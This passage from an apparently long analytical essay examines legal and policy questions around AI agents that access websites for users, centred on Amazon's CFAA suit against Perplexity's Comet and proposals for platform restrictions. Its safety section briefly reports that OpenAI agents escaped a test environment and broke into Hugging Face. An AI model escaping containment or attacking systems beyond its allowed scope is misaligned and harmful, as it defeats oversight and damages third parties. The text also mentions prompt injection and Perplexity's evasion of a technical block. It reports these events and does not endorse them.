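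In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) gives a political reason for such a right. Boulos argues that platforms run so much of daily life that their power over people resembles a government's, and that users need tools the platforms do not control. Boulos, who also co-wrote the paper by Pattison and colleagues, has an interest in the outcome because Boulos's employer, Imbue, builds tools for AI agents.

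Platforms shut out useful tools long before the current agents. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) describes Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive post. After Block Party became popular, Twitter ended the app's free access, and the startup failed.

Zhang and Xu give an economic reason. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they agree how to share the gains. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform spends on security. They split the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds to the gains across every order in which the three could join.

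If the platform may block the agent at will, the user and the agent's provider can achieve little without the platform's consent, so their share of the gains is small. They foresee this and invest too little. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, both invest more, but the provider spends too little on safety because it bears only part of any harm to the platform and bystanders.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour a middle course in which agents that pass checks on matters such as user authorisation, request rates and data collection get protected access, and the platform can refuse the rest. In their simulations this wastes less value than either extreme, but they chose the parameters for illustration, and the result depends on whether certifiers can tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

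In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would establish a right to authorise an agent for certain online activities, such as e-commerce, according to a summary by his office (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the act would apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, and that agents would owe duties to their users. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify whether an agent fulfils those duties.

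Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, suggests a different compromise, in which delegation determines whom an agent acts for and the platform's permission determines where it may act. Taken literally, this returns the veto to the platform. If the rail company decides whether agents may enter at all, the passenger's delegation has effect only as far as the company allows.

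The case for limiting the owner's power is strong when the platform is one people can hardly avoid, and much weaker when it is a hobby forum. A size threshold, like the one in Warner's draft, is a sensible way to reflect this difference.

### "No more, no less"

Bandara and colleagues propose a simpler principle, agent-as-human-proxy, under which an agent has the same presumption of access as the person it acts for, "no more, no less". An agent may read any page that people can read without an account, and a user's subscription covers the user's agent too. The agent may not copy a million pages for resale, because the user may not do so either.

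Sites would then limit the rate of requests instead of blocking agents. In one example, a site gives personal agents 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) a day for free. That is roughly 75,000 English words, more than most people read in a day. So "no more" applies to what the agent may access, and only loosely to how much it may read.

The principle has two exceptions, commercial training and aggregation for many users, because no person reads millions of pages to train a model or passes on what they read to millions of others at once. In these cases operators would need new terms, such as a licence for training or a collective royalty scheme like those for streamed music.

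This principle sets clearer limits on agents than the argument of Pattison and colleagues does, and it also covers payment. If a page is free for people, it is free for their agents. But free pages often rely on people seeing their advertisements. An agent that skips the advertisements gets the page on better terms than its user would, which "no more" should rule out. Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents could pass advertisements on to their users, but admit that operators have little incentive to do this.

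The economists Fradkin and Imas, whose proposal Rinehart reports, would protect an agent only if it runs in the user's browser under the user's login, does only what the user has asked for, declares that it is an AI agent and for whom it acts, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. The browser condition would exclude Muse, which runs on a virtual machine, even when it does the same errand as Comet. That distinction seems morally arbitrary, whatever its legal merits.

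### Five hard cases

A newspaper subscriber asks an agent to read and summarise a paywalled article. By this argument, the newspaper should let the agent in because the subscriber has paid and could read the article without an agent. The argument does not apply to a user without a subscription. Bandara and colleagues propose that the subscriber issue a token that records the subscription, the authorised agent, the permitted uses and an expiry date, and that prohibits training and redistribution.

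This is acceptable if the text goes only to the subscriber. But publishers also sell AI companies licences to use their articles in answers, so an operator that kept the subscriber's copy to answer other people's questions would get the benefit of such a licence for the price of one subscription. It would be in the same position as Brian Rich with the LendingTree password.

A member of an online group for bereaved parents sends an agent to read the week's posts and write replies. The member is allowed to do both, so under this argument the agent is presumed to be allowed to as well. Pattison and colleagues would let the group exclude agents, but only as an exception with a concrete justification.

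A group whose members write about painful things should not have to prove harm before it excludes agents. Members write on the understanding that other people will read and answer them, and membership, like a place in an exam, entitles someone to take part in person. Zhang and Xu point out that delegation in closed social networks may expose messages from people who delegated nothing, and that machine-written replies leave readers unsure whether a person meant them. A ban on agents should not cover a blind member who has software read the posts aloud and then dictates a reply, because that member is still taking part in person.

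Suppose a thousand users each ask an agent to check the fare for the same train every minute. Together the agents make 1.44 million checks a day, or about 17 a second. If the same people looked by hand three times a day, they would make 3,000. Each user may look at the fare, and if that permission extends to the user's agent, each agent's checks are acceptable on their own. But the total can become a burden. The rail company may then limit how often agents check, but it has no good reason to ban them.

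The operator could instead check once a minute and pass the fare to all thousand users, which would take only 1,440 checks a day. But this is aggregation for many users, so under Bandara and colleagues' principle the operator could not rely on its users' permissions. The principle thus favours the method that burdens the site a thousand times more. A better rule would encourage shared checks, for example by letting the company provide a fare feed and require agents to use it.

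An agent might rebook a seat for a user while its operator keeps the pages it loads to train a model. Pattison and colleagues treat this as a breach of the agent's delegated scope, Wu treats it as a use of the session for the operator's own ends, and Bandara and colleagues list it as one of their two exceptions. All three rightly deny it protection.

The reason matters, though, because the user may have agreed to the training when accepting the operator's terms, which would arguably bring it within the scope the user granted. A firmer objection is that the user could not give this permission, since the rail company let the passenger see the booking but not license it to an AI company. The passenger also cannot consent for the colleague whose name is on the same page.

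The rail company is also unlikely to find out. The agent has to fetch the booking page anyway, and the operator can copy it later without sending another request, so the copying wouldn't appear in the server requests that Wu expects platforms to examine for such misuse. Wu expects platforms to learn the rest through disclosure in court. Operators have a strong incentive to copy pages this way. By one estimate that Pattison and colleagues cite, training scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025.

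**A company's own data.** A firm may keep its staff's messages in Slack, which Salesforce owns, and want an outside AI tool to search them. Boulos reports that Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack data. Pattison and colleagues accept that their principle, applied consistently, covers data that business-software suppliers hold for their customers.

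The firm has a stronger claim against the supplier than a shopper has against a shop, because the messages are the firm's own records and the supplier mainly stores them. But the permission must come from the firm. Kerr argues on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that an employee cannot authorise an outsider's access by sharing company login details for the outsider's own purposes. An employee who connects an agent for work has a stronger case, but the employer granted the access and may still forbid its use through an agent.

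A tool that searches messages for a firm's whole workforce should not count as aggregation if the results stay within the firm and respect each employee's permissions, since everyone the tool serves then works for the same customer. A strict reading of Bandara and colleagues would again call it aggregation because it serves many people.

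## Who is accessing the computer, according to anti-hacking law

Even if a passenger has a moral right to send an agent to the rail site, the agent's operator may face a claim that it broke into a computer. In the United States, such a claim usually rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. The act also lets victims sue for damages, and companies have used it against one another for years. The same wording applies in civil and criminal cases, so a judge who reads it broadly in a lawsuit between two companies also expands what counts as a crime.

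According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and thereby obtained information. The computer must be "protected", as nearly anything connected to the internet is, and the plaintiff must have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

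Agents complicate two of these elements. Access concerns who entered the computer, and authorisation concerns whether that party had permission. If the passenger is the one entering the booking page, permission is easy to show because the rail company issued the account. If Perplexity is the one entering, it may need its own permission, which the rail company may have refused in writing. Wu notes that parties to these cases rarely disputed who had accessed the computer, presumably because it was obvious, and courts focused almost entirely on authorisation.

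### Three cases about permission

In 2008 Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks. It offered $100 to users who recruited enough friends, and if a user clicked to take part, Power's software sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the users' consent had arguably been enough until the letter arrived, but that from then on Power needed Facebook's permission as well.

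The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has ejected this person, the friend's key gives them no right to return. The comparison is persuasive largely because the shotgun gives the bank an excellent reason to eject them, but the rule the court adopted did not require Facebook to have a reason.

The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database, although department policy allowed officers to use the database only for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to open the database and the policy restricted only the purpose of a search. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person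 either can or cannot enter a given part of a system. The court warned that a broader reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

A year later, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this test to public web pages. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued. The court upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, since a page open to everyone probably has no gate to get past. LinkedIn later won a contract claim against hiQ.

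An agent that reads the rail company's public timetable is therefore fairly safe from the CFAA in the western states. The law is less clear about the booking page. *Power Ventures* suggests that the company can withdraw the operator's permission by letter, while *Van Buren* suggests that a rule against one kind of software may not make access unauthorized for a customer with a valid password. An analysis of Amazon's case against Perplexity, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes the second view, arguing that the CFAA does not cover violations that amount to breach of contract.

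### How Amazon and Perplexity fell out

Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves. An agent in a browser can do this through the user-agent string, a line of text that the browser sends with each request to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown Amazon when a user had switched on the Assistant, the agent built into its Comet browser. Comet looked like Google Chrome to Amazon's servers.

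The complaint, as PPC Land recounts it, says Amazon warned Perplexity for months that agents had to act openly in its shop and that Comet's agent was not welcome there. Dmitry Shevelenko, a Perplexity executive, allegedly replied that Comet was not "agentic", although the company's marketing described it that way. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Its engineers had worked out a digital fingerprint for the agent from network traffic and browser data. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed the barrier. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September without success.

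In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's security work. It also pointed to Perplexity's terms, which gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon further complained that Comet did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery. This last complaint has little to do with hacking, and it suggests that Amazon was also defending its control over how people shop.

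Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), likened Perplexity to an intruder who works with "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon made the more modest request that Perplexity be open about its agent and respect Amazon's limits on what the agent did in private accounts. Perplexity answered that customers' passwords stayed on their own machines and that Amazon cared more about advertising than about happy shoppers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon was meanwhile developing its own agent, Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' sites.

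On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. Jones Day (2026) explains that she followed *Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission, but without authorization by Amazon". Perplexity argued that it would lose its head start in AI shopping. According to Courthouse News, Chesney rejected this argument because Comet could still work on other websites.

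Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note that the injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it just before it was due to start, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the pause was to last for the whole appeal.

### The argument over the key

Chesney had treated Perplexity as the party accessing Amazon's servers and considered only whether Perplexity had permission. On appeal, Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed the servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the retailer's servers.

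Two groups of outside organisations filed briefs in support. EFF, whose co-signatories included the browser maker Mozilla, explained which machine connects to which. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with its Northern California affiliate and the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking statutes. These groups have a stake in the case even if they care little about Perplexity. Knight has long defended journalists and researchers who study platforms with automated tools, and a company that can turn its own objection into a hacking claim can bring one against those journalists and researchers too.

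Amazon had a good case on the precedents. In *Power Ventures*, users consented to the access, Facebook sent a letter and blocked Power, and Power got around the block. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon had followed almost the same steps. Amazon also had a practical point, since a shop that holds millions of customers' addresses and card details has to tell customers from intruders, and software disguised as an ordinary browser makes this harder, whatever its purpose.

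At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the situation could be seen as the user handing Perplexity the key and Perplexity going in. Tung said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The judges also asked whether Perplexity had the unlawful intent that the act requires.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The panel, which included Tung, chose a different analogy and vacated the injunction. It held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. According to Wilson Sonsini, this was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, and District Judge John Hinderaker was the third member of the panel (SCC Online, 2026).

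The panel reasoned partly from the wording of the CFAA. To access a computer is to enter it, and the Act punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, which includes both people and companies. The panel wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one who accesses a computer. Perplexity could be, because it is a company.

Perplexity prevailed because only the user's computer contacts Amazon, even though the Assistant relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers, as the panel noted in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook's platform. Ropes & Gray (2026) add that the earlier court had assumed access without analysing it, so the panel could leave the precedent standing and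 confine it to authorisation. EFF welcomed the court's account of what a browser does as technically accurate.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had violated the anti-hacking law, the customers who told it to shop might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. Their possible liability is a strong reason for caution, since millions of people are starting to use such tools.

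The argument from the route is weaker, because the route can't be all that matters. Perplexity's position does look much like that of someone who guides a friend by telephone through the friend's own filing cabinet, without entering the house. But criminals routinely attack banks through hijacked home computers, and nobody would accept that the owner of such a computer is the one accessing the bank. The owner didn't ask for the attack, whereas a Comet user asked for the shoes. The court therefore needed some account of who was directing the visit.

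The panel reached the same result for the same reasons under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, but this is the weakest step in the opinion. The statute fits that reasoning even less well than the CFAA does, because it defines access more broadly and, by the panel's own account, concerns the person "accessing or causing the access". Perplexity's servers choose each click, which sounds much like causing the access.

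Amazon also failed to meet the other conditions for an injunction. Its evidence of harm included the worry that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, which the panel found weak and abstract. Its security concerns did not convince the judges either. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the opinion is narrow, despite having called the lower court's decision "shockingly poor". "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote. It decided only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the two anti-hacking statutes on the evidence so far, and did not rule on contract or tort claims. It also left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in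 a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's power to regulate its customers through its terms of service.

That footnote matters to users. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks in an appended comment what the ruling means for them if Perplexity is not liable. A user who enters with a valid password is in a strong position under *Van Buren*. But if Amazon told a particular customer not to access its site with Comet, and the customer did so again, the reasoning of *Power Ventures* could in principle apply to that customer. The panel wanted to avoid exposing users to criminal liability, yet it has made them the only party whose authorisation counts.

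### Amazon tries again

Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that the panel should have deferred to the lower court's findings of fact. It also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" and must be able to set the terms of entry for them. The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

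System owners are probably well placed to spot a dangerous agent. It is less clear that a hacking statute helps, because the CFAA covers only intentional access, and neither the user nor the operator intends the damage an agent does by accident.

In an amended complaint on 21 September 2026, Amazon accused Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The court's ruling for Perplexity depended on its finding that they do not, so the ruling would lose its factual basis if Amazon proves otherwise. However, Constantin observes that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

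The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. The popup shown to Muse's users cited Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed", and so addressed the customers rather than Meta.

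### An agent in a data centre

The ruling is harder to apply to Meta's Muse than to Perplexity's Comet, because Muse's requests reach the shop from a data centre. Perplexity's win depended on the point that it "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", which would be hard to say of Meta. Cooley therefore warns developers that agents run a greater risk if they do not relay their requests through the user's computer.

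Meta is not necessarily the one accessing Amazon. Office workers often use a rented remote computer. When they visit a shop's website this way, the host's machines send every request, but nobody thinks the host is the visitor. Goldman brings up a similar copyright case. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on equipment in its own facilities, and in 2008 a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. On that reasoning, the person who sends Muse to buy shoes is the one accessing Amazon.

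Perplexity's servers decide which pages Comet opens along the way, and the panel did not treat that as access. Muse's decisions about which pages to open should not count as access either, even though a recorder stores exactly the programme its owner picked. The remaining difference between Muse and Comet is the address from which the request leaves, and it would be odd for a crime to depend on that. Most users could not say where their agent runs, and an operator could move the same assistant from one place to the other in a software update.

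The operator's control is a better reason to treat hosted agents differently. The operator of a hosted agent holds the session cookie and can keep working in the account while the user's own computer is off. The panel's remark about control leaves room for a court to give this weight, but the panel did not say how much control would be too much.

### Ticketmaster and the ticket software

RMG Technologies sold software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats faster than any person could. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG helped, for instance by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

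If the user of a tool is always the one who accesses the site, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers one by one. One way to avoid that result is to distinguish the two companies by the route the data took, since RMG's relay machines did contact Ticketmaster's. Goldman also raises the possibility that Amazon should win too, but on a different theory. Goldman expects courts to examine closely how each company helps its users and to declare the company the real actor once its help crosses a line that nobody can yet identify. That would make lawsuits expensive and their results hard to predict.

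The relay also got round a block. Perplexity's August 2025 update did the same without a relay. Evading a block may show that an operator knew it was unwelcome, which is relevant to whether the access was authorised, but it doesn't show who accessed the computer.

Operators may also be liable for access by others. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by inducing another party to enter part of Ryanair's website. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved a loss of $5,000. Even so, the verdict shows that a company can be at risk when it recruits another party to send the requests, at least if that party has no right to be on the site.

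### Whose errand it is

Wu would presume that an agent acts on its user's behalf, wherever the agent runs. The user's authorisation would then cover the operator, which would need its own permission only where it used the access for its own ends.

The idea comes from the law of agency, in which a person's authority to act for another covers only the purpose for which it was given. An employer has to pay for an accident that a driver causes while on the employer's business, but not for one on a personal detour. Wu traces this principle to an English case of 1834.

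The closest American precedent is *Oracle v. Rimini* (2018). Rimini supported companies that had licensed Oracle's software, and used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for them, although Oracle's terms forbade such tools. The Ninth Circuit held that using a forbidden method did not violate California's computer-access statute if the customer was allowed to have the files. By the same reasoning, an agent operator would not violate the statute by using a booking page that its customer is allowed to use, even if the site's terms forbid agents, which is the result Wu wants.

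The test is also consistent with *Power Ventures*. Power's invitations advertised Power, so a court could find that it had used its users' accounts for its own campaign. This consistency is an advantage because lower courts in the western states cannot ignore that decision.

The table shows how three approaches would treat an operator that the platform has told to stay out.

| The operator's conduct | Judge Chesney | The Ninth Circuit panel | Wu |
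|---|---|---|---|
| Comet buys shoes from the user's own computer | Probably unlawful | The user accesses the shop, so the operator is probably not liable | Lawful, under the user's authorisation |
| Muse buys the same shoes from a data centre | Probably unlawful | Open | Lawful, under the user's authorisation |
| Either agent also uses the login to gather prices for its operator | Probably unlawful | Open, and may depend on the operator's control | The operator needs its own permission |

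*Van Buren* poses a problem for Wu's exception. The Supreme Court held that a police sergeant's corrupt purpose did not make a permitted search a crime, yet Wu's exception makes an operator's liability depend on purpose. Wu could answer that the sergeant had his own right to enter, whereas an operator only borrows the user's, and a borrowed right can be limited to a particular purpose. That answer is fair and matches Kerr's view of borrowed passwords. But two identical requests, sent from the same machine with the same cookie, could still be lawful or criminal depending on what the operator wanted.

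The exception is also hard to apply when an operator has mixed motives. Operators keep records of sessions to fix faults, and the same records can improve the product. Wu would ask whether a use goes beyond what the user's immediate command requires, but much ordinary engineering goes beyond that too. California courts have faced a similar problem in wiretapping cases. Some treat a company that records conversations for a website as an extension of the website if the company does not use the recordings itself. Others ask whether the company could use them. Few agent operators would count as extensions of their users under the stricter test, since most could use the pages they receive for their own purposes.

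Amazon would object most to what happens when an operator evades a block. Wu does not think Perplexity's update defeats the presumption, because Amazon's barrier targeted the software while the customer's password stayed valid. Wu regards the barrier as a term of service "dressed in code". But *Van Buren* left open which barriers count, and Judge Breyer held in the Craigslist case that evading a block on internet addresses was unauthorised access. If Wu is right, when a platform builds barriers against an agent it believes is unsafe, the operator can keep breaking them without committing a computer crime.

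Wu replies that platforms have other remedies, such as contract claims and closing the accounts of customers who break the rules. Nothing in the record suggests that Amazon had closed any account over Comet, but this shows less than Wu implies, because a shop has obvious reasons to sue a rival before punishing its own customers. Even so, Wu is right that the CFAA is too blunt for these disputes. If any platform's objection were enough to create a hacking claim, Amazon could itself face such claims over Buy For Me.

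### Europe and Britain

A European court would probably spend less time on who sent the request. The 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right", at least where the intruder infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. The right can come from the system's owner or from "another right holder of the system or of part of it". A passenger could perhaps claim to be the right holder for their own booking, though the directive does not define "right holder".

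Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not, on its own, lead to criminal liability. Breaking a clause against bots would therefore not make the rebooking agent a hacker in Europe. The outcome is less certain if an operator evades a technical block, as Perplexity did in August 2025, because a court might regard the block as a security measure even though the customer's password still worked.

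German competition law makes a similar distinction. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a travel portal did not compete unfairly merely because it booked flights for customers through Ryanair's website against the airline's terms. The court indicated that overcoming a technical barrier could make the practice unfair.

The argument on which Perplexity won its appeal would probably fail in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure unauthorised access to data on any computer, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The computer that performs the function can be the user's own. Perplexity's servers make the user's browser click, which seems to count as causing a computer to perform a function, whichever machine contacts the shop.

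The next question would be whether the access was authorised. Section 17 requires consent from somebody entitled to control "access of the kind in question". The rail company clearly qualifies, and a passenger might too, for their own booking page, but a court could decide that access by an AI agent is of a different kind from access by the passenger. An operator that had received a letter like Amazon's could hardly claim not to know of the objection. But the act creates only criminal offences, so a British rail company could not use it to sue for damages as Amazon did under the CFAA.

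### China

In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made with the manufacturer ZTE. The assistant operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping, as the phone's owner would. Within days, some users were logged out of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and other large apps such as Alipay and Taobao also made it harder to use the assistant. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

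The taps took place on the owner's phone with the owner's login, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the owner would be the one accessing WeChat. Chinese courts have approached comparable disputes mainly through unfair competition law, where it matters much less who accessed the system. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a case against Maimai, a career-networking app that had taken users' profile data from the social network Weibo. The court required Weibo to have the user's consent to collect the data, and Maimai to have Weibo's consent to obtain it and the user's separate consent to use it. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, also forbids businesses to evade technical measures to obtain data that another business lawfully holds.

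The Maimai rule, if applied to phone assistants, would give WeChat the same veto that Facebook won in *Power Ventures*. But Maimai took the data to build its own network. An assistant that sends one message at its owner's request takes almost nothing for ByteDance, and requiring WeChat's consent for that too would extend the rule well beyond the facts of the Maimai case.

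## When a platform may refuse or restrict an agent

Despite its defeat in the Ninth Circuit, Amazon can still block agents by technical means, as it has done with Muse since September 2026. American law does not generally require a shop to explain why it blocks them. Pattison and colleagues propose a principle of proportional restriction, under which a platform may limit users' agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means.

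They take the idea from constitutional law, where judges use it to review what governments do, and divide it into three tests:

1. The restriction is suited to its aim, so it would actually help to prevent the harm.
2. It is necessary, because no gentler measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

A restriction has to pass all three. The platform also needs evidence of the harm, beyond speculation about what agents might do one day. This evidence may come from past incidents, audits, or safety tests that show a credible way for an agent to cause damage.

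A test designed for governments is demanding when applied to a shop. Pattison and colleagues justify it by arguing that platforms, like governments, have power over what other people may lawfully do. Amazon has this power but a florist has hardly any, so the test should be stricter for Amazon.

### A ban, a limit, a fee and a confirmation

Suppose the thousand agents each checking a fare every minute, about 17 requests a second in all, slow the rail company's site at busy times.

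A total ban on agents would reduce the load, but perhaps by less than the company hopes, because it would remove the agents that identify themselves but not those that look like people. Even if every agent obeyed, the ban would fail the second test. A limit of one check per user every ten minutes would cut the load to fewer than two requests a second without affecting an agent that opens four pages to rebook a seat.

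A total ban can pass the second test when the aim is to reserve a place for people. A rate limit would not keep agents out of the bereaved parents' group. The test also depends on what the owner is able to do. A volunteer who runs a hobby forum may be unable to tell an agent that uses the site lightly from one that overloads it, and the only tool available may be a network company's switch that blocks all bots.

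The rate limit is easy to justify, since its main effect is that a passenger hears about a cheaper fare up to ten minutes late. But a limit of two pages an hour would make the rebooking practically impossible and so would amount to a ban. A limit on requests per internet address would throttle Muse, whose users share addresses in data centres, but barely affect Comet, whose users each have their own. Counting requests per user is fairer, but the company can only do this if agents can prove whom they act for.

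A fee that rises with use is suited to recovering costs. If a news site earns $10 in advertising per thousand page views by people, an agent that opens four pages and shows nobody the advertisements costs the site four cents. If the operator pays four cents, the site is no worse off and the user hardly notices, but a $5 charge would keep out nearly everyone. The rail company has a weaker case for charging the rebooking agent at all, because it makes its money from ticket sales, and four pages cost it about the same whether a passenger or an agent opens them.

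The last measure is a ban on purchases without human confirmation. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, requires agents that buy on a user's behalf to include a human review step, according to Rinehart. This helps prevent mistaken purchases only if a person does the reviewing. An agent in the user's browser could press the confirmation button itself, so a careful platform would send the request somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as the user's phone. Even then, people who approve ten requests a day may stop reading them.

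Whether confirmation is necessary depends on the purchase. It is hard to think of a less restrictive measure that would prevent the loss on a nonrefundable train ticket, but a spending cap would work as well for a monthly order of cat food that the shop will take back. Requiring confirmation can also make some users miss purchases they want, because an agent cannot buy cheap seats that go on sale at three in the morning while its user is asleep. The rule is easiest to defend if it covers only expensive or irreversible purchases and lets users approve a specific purchase in advance.

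### The reasons platforms give

**Server costs.** Agents cost platforms money, and an American court once accepted a small burden on a platform's servers as grounds for blocking a crawler. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling eBay's site. Pattison and colleagues note that the crawler made up only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but the judge was concerned that other aggregators would follow if this one could continue. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court took a stricter view of what counts as trespass. A former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the court found no trespass because the messages had not damaged or impaired the company's servers.

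Platforms can fairly argue that they should not have to wait for their servers to fail before they act, but this supports limits and fees rather than outright refusal. A platform may in any case block training crawlers, which cause most of the load from AI bots.

Fraud prevention is a good reason to turn away agents that will not identify themselves, because an undeclared agent using a customer's password may look to a shop just like a thief using a stolen one. This reason becomes weaker once an agent can prove who sent it, but it does not disappear. Text hidden on a web page can make even a genuine agent follow someone else's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A shop may therefore reasonably demand extra checks before an agent changes a delivery address or adds a bank card, but the risk of fraud does not justify stopping the agent from comparing prices.

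**Safety.** A platform can block an agent from buying controlled substances, an example given by Pattison and colleagues. In a more alarming case, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says about 700 agents carried out the attack.

No user had sent those agents, so the attack is weak evidence about shopping assistants in general. It is much better evidence that a platform should not have to take an operator's word about a new model. Platforms may object that proof of danger tends to come after the damage, and they cannot test every operator's agent. It would be reasonable for the operator to supply safety results before a new model gets access to payments, and for the platform to produce evidence if it wants to keep the agent out after that.

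Other people's privacy is a strong reason to refuse an agent on a social network, where an agent that reads its user's messages also reads what friends wrote, but a weak one on a page of shoes for sale. Even where the reason applies, the platform can often take a milder measure than refusal. The rail company could build an interface that returns the passenger's own seat and leaves out the colleague's name and phone number.

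**Advertising revenue.** Pattison and colleagues suggest that a platform is not entitled to block agents to protect its advertising revenue. They expect other income to replace it, such as licence fees from AI companies, charges for each page a bot fetches and tiny payments negotiated by agents. But they accept that restrictions based on cost may be justified if independent publishers lose their income before these alternatives mature. The two positions are compatible if lost advertising can justify a fee but not a ban.

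Even the case for the fee depends on what the advertising pays for. A free newspaper has almost no other income. Amazon's shoppers already pay for what they buy, yet it earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who paid to appear higher in its search results. An agent that skips a sponsored listing and finds a better kettle is doing its job, though Amazon could argue that the advertising income helps to keep prices low.

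**Protecting the platform's own agent** from competition is not a valid reason to refuse other agents, because a rival's success is not a harm that justifies shutting out the tools of the platform's own customers. Few companies would give this reason openly. They are more likely to cite security, and a useful check is whether the platform's own agent has to follow the same rule. If outside agents need confirmation for every purchase and the platform's agent needs none, the platform should have to explain the difference. Sometimes it can, because it has tested its own agent and can read all of that agent's records. But this doesn't justify stricter rules for a rival that submits to the same tests and provides equivalent records.

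### Whether owners must help their rivals

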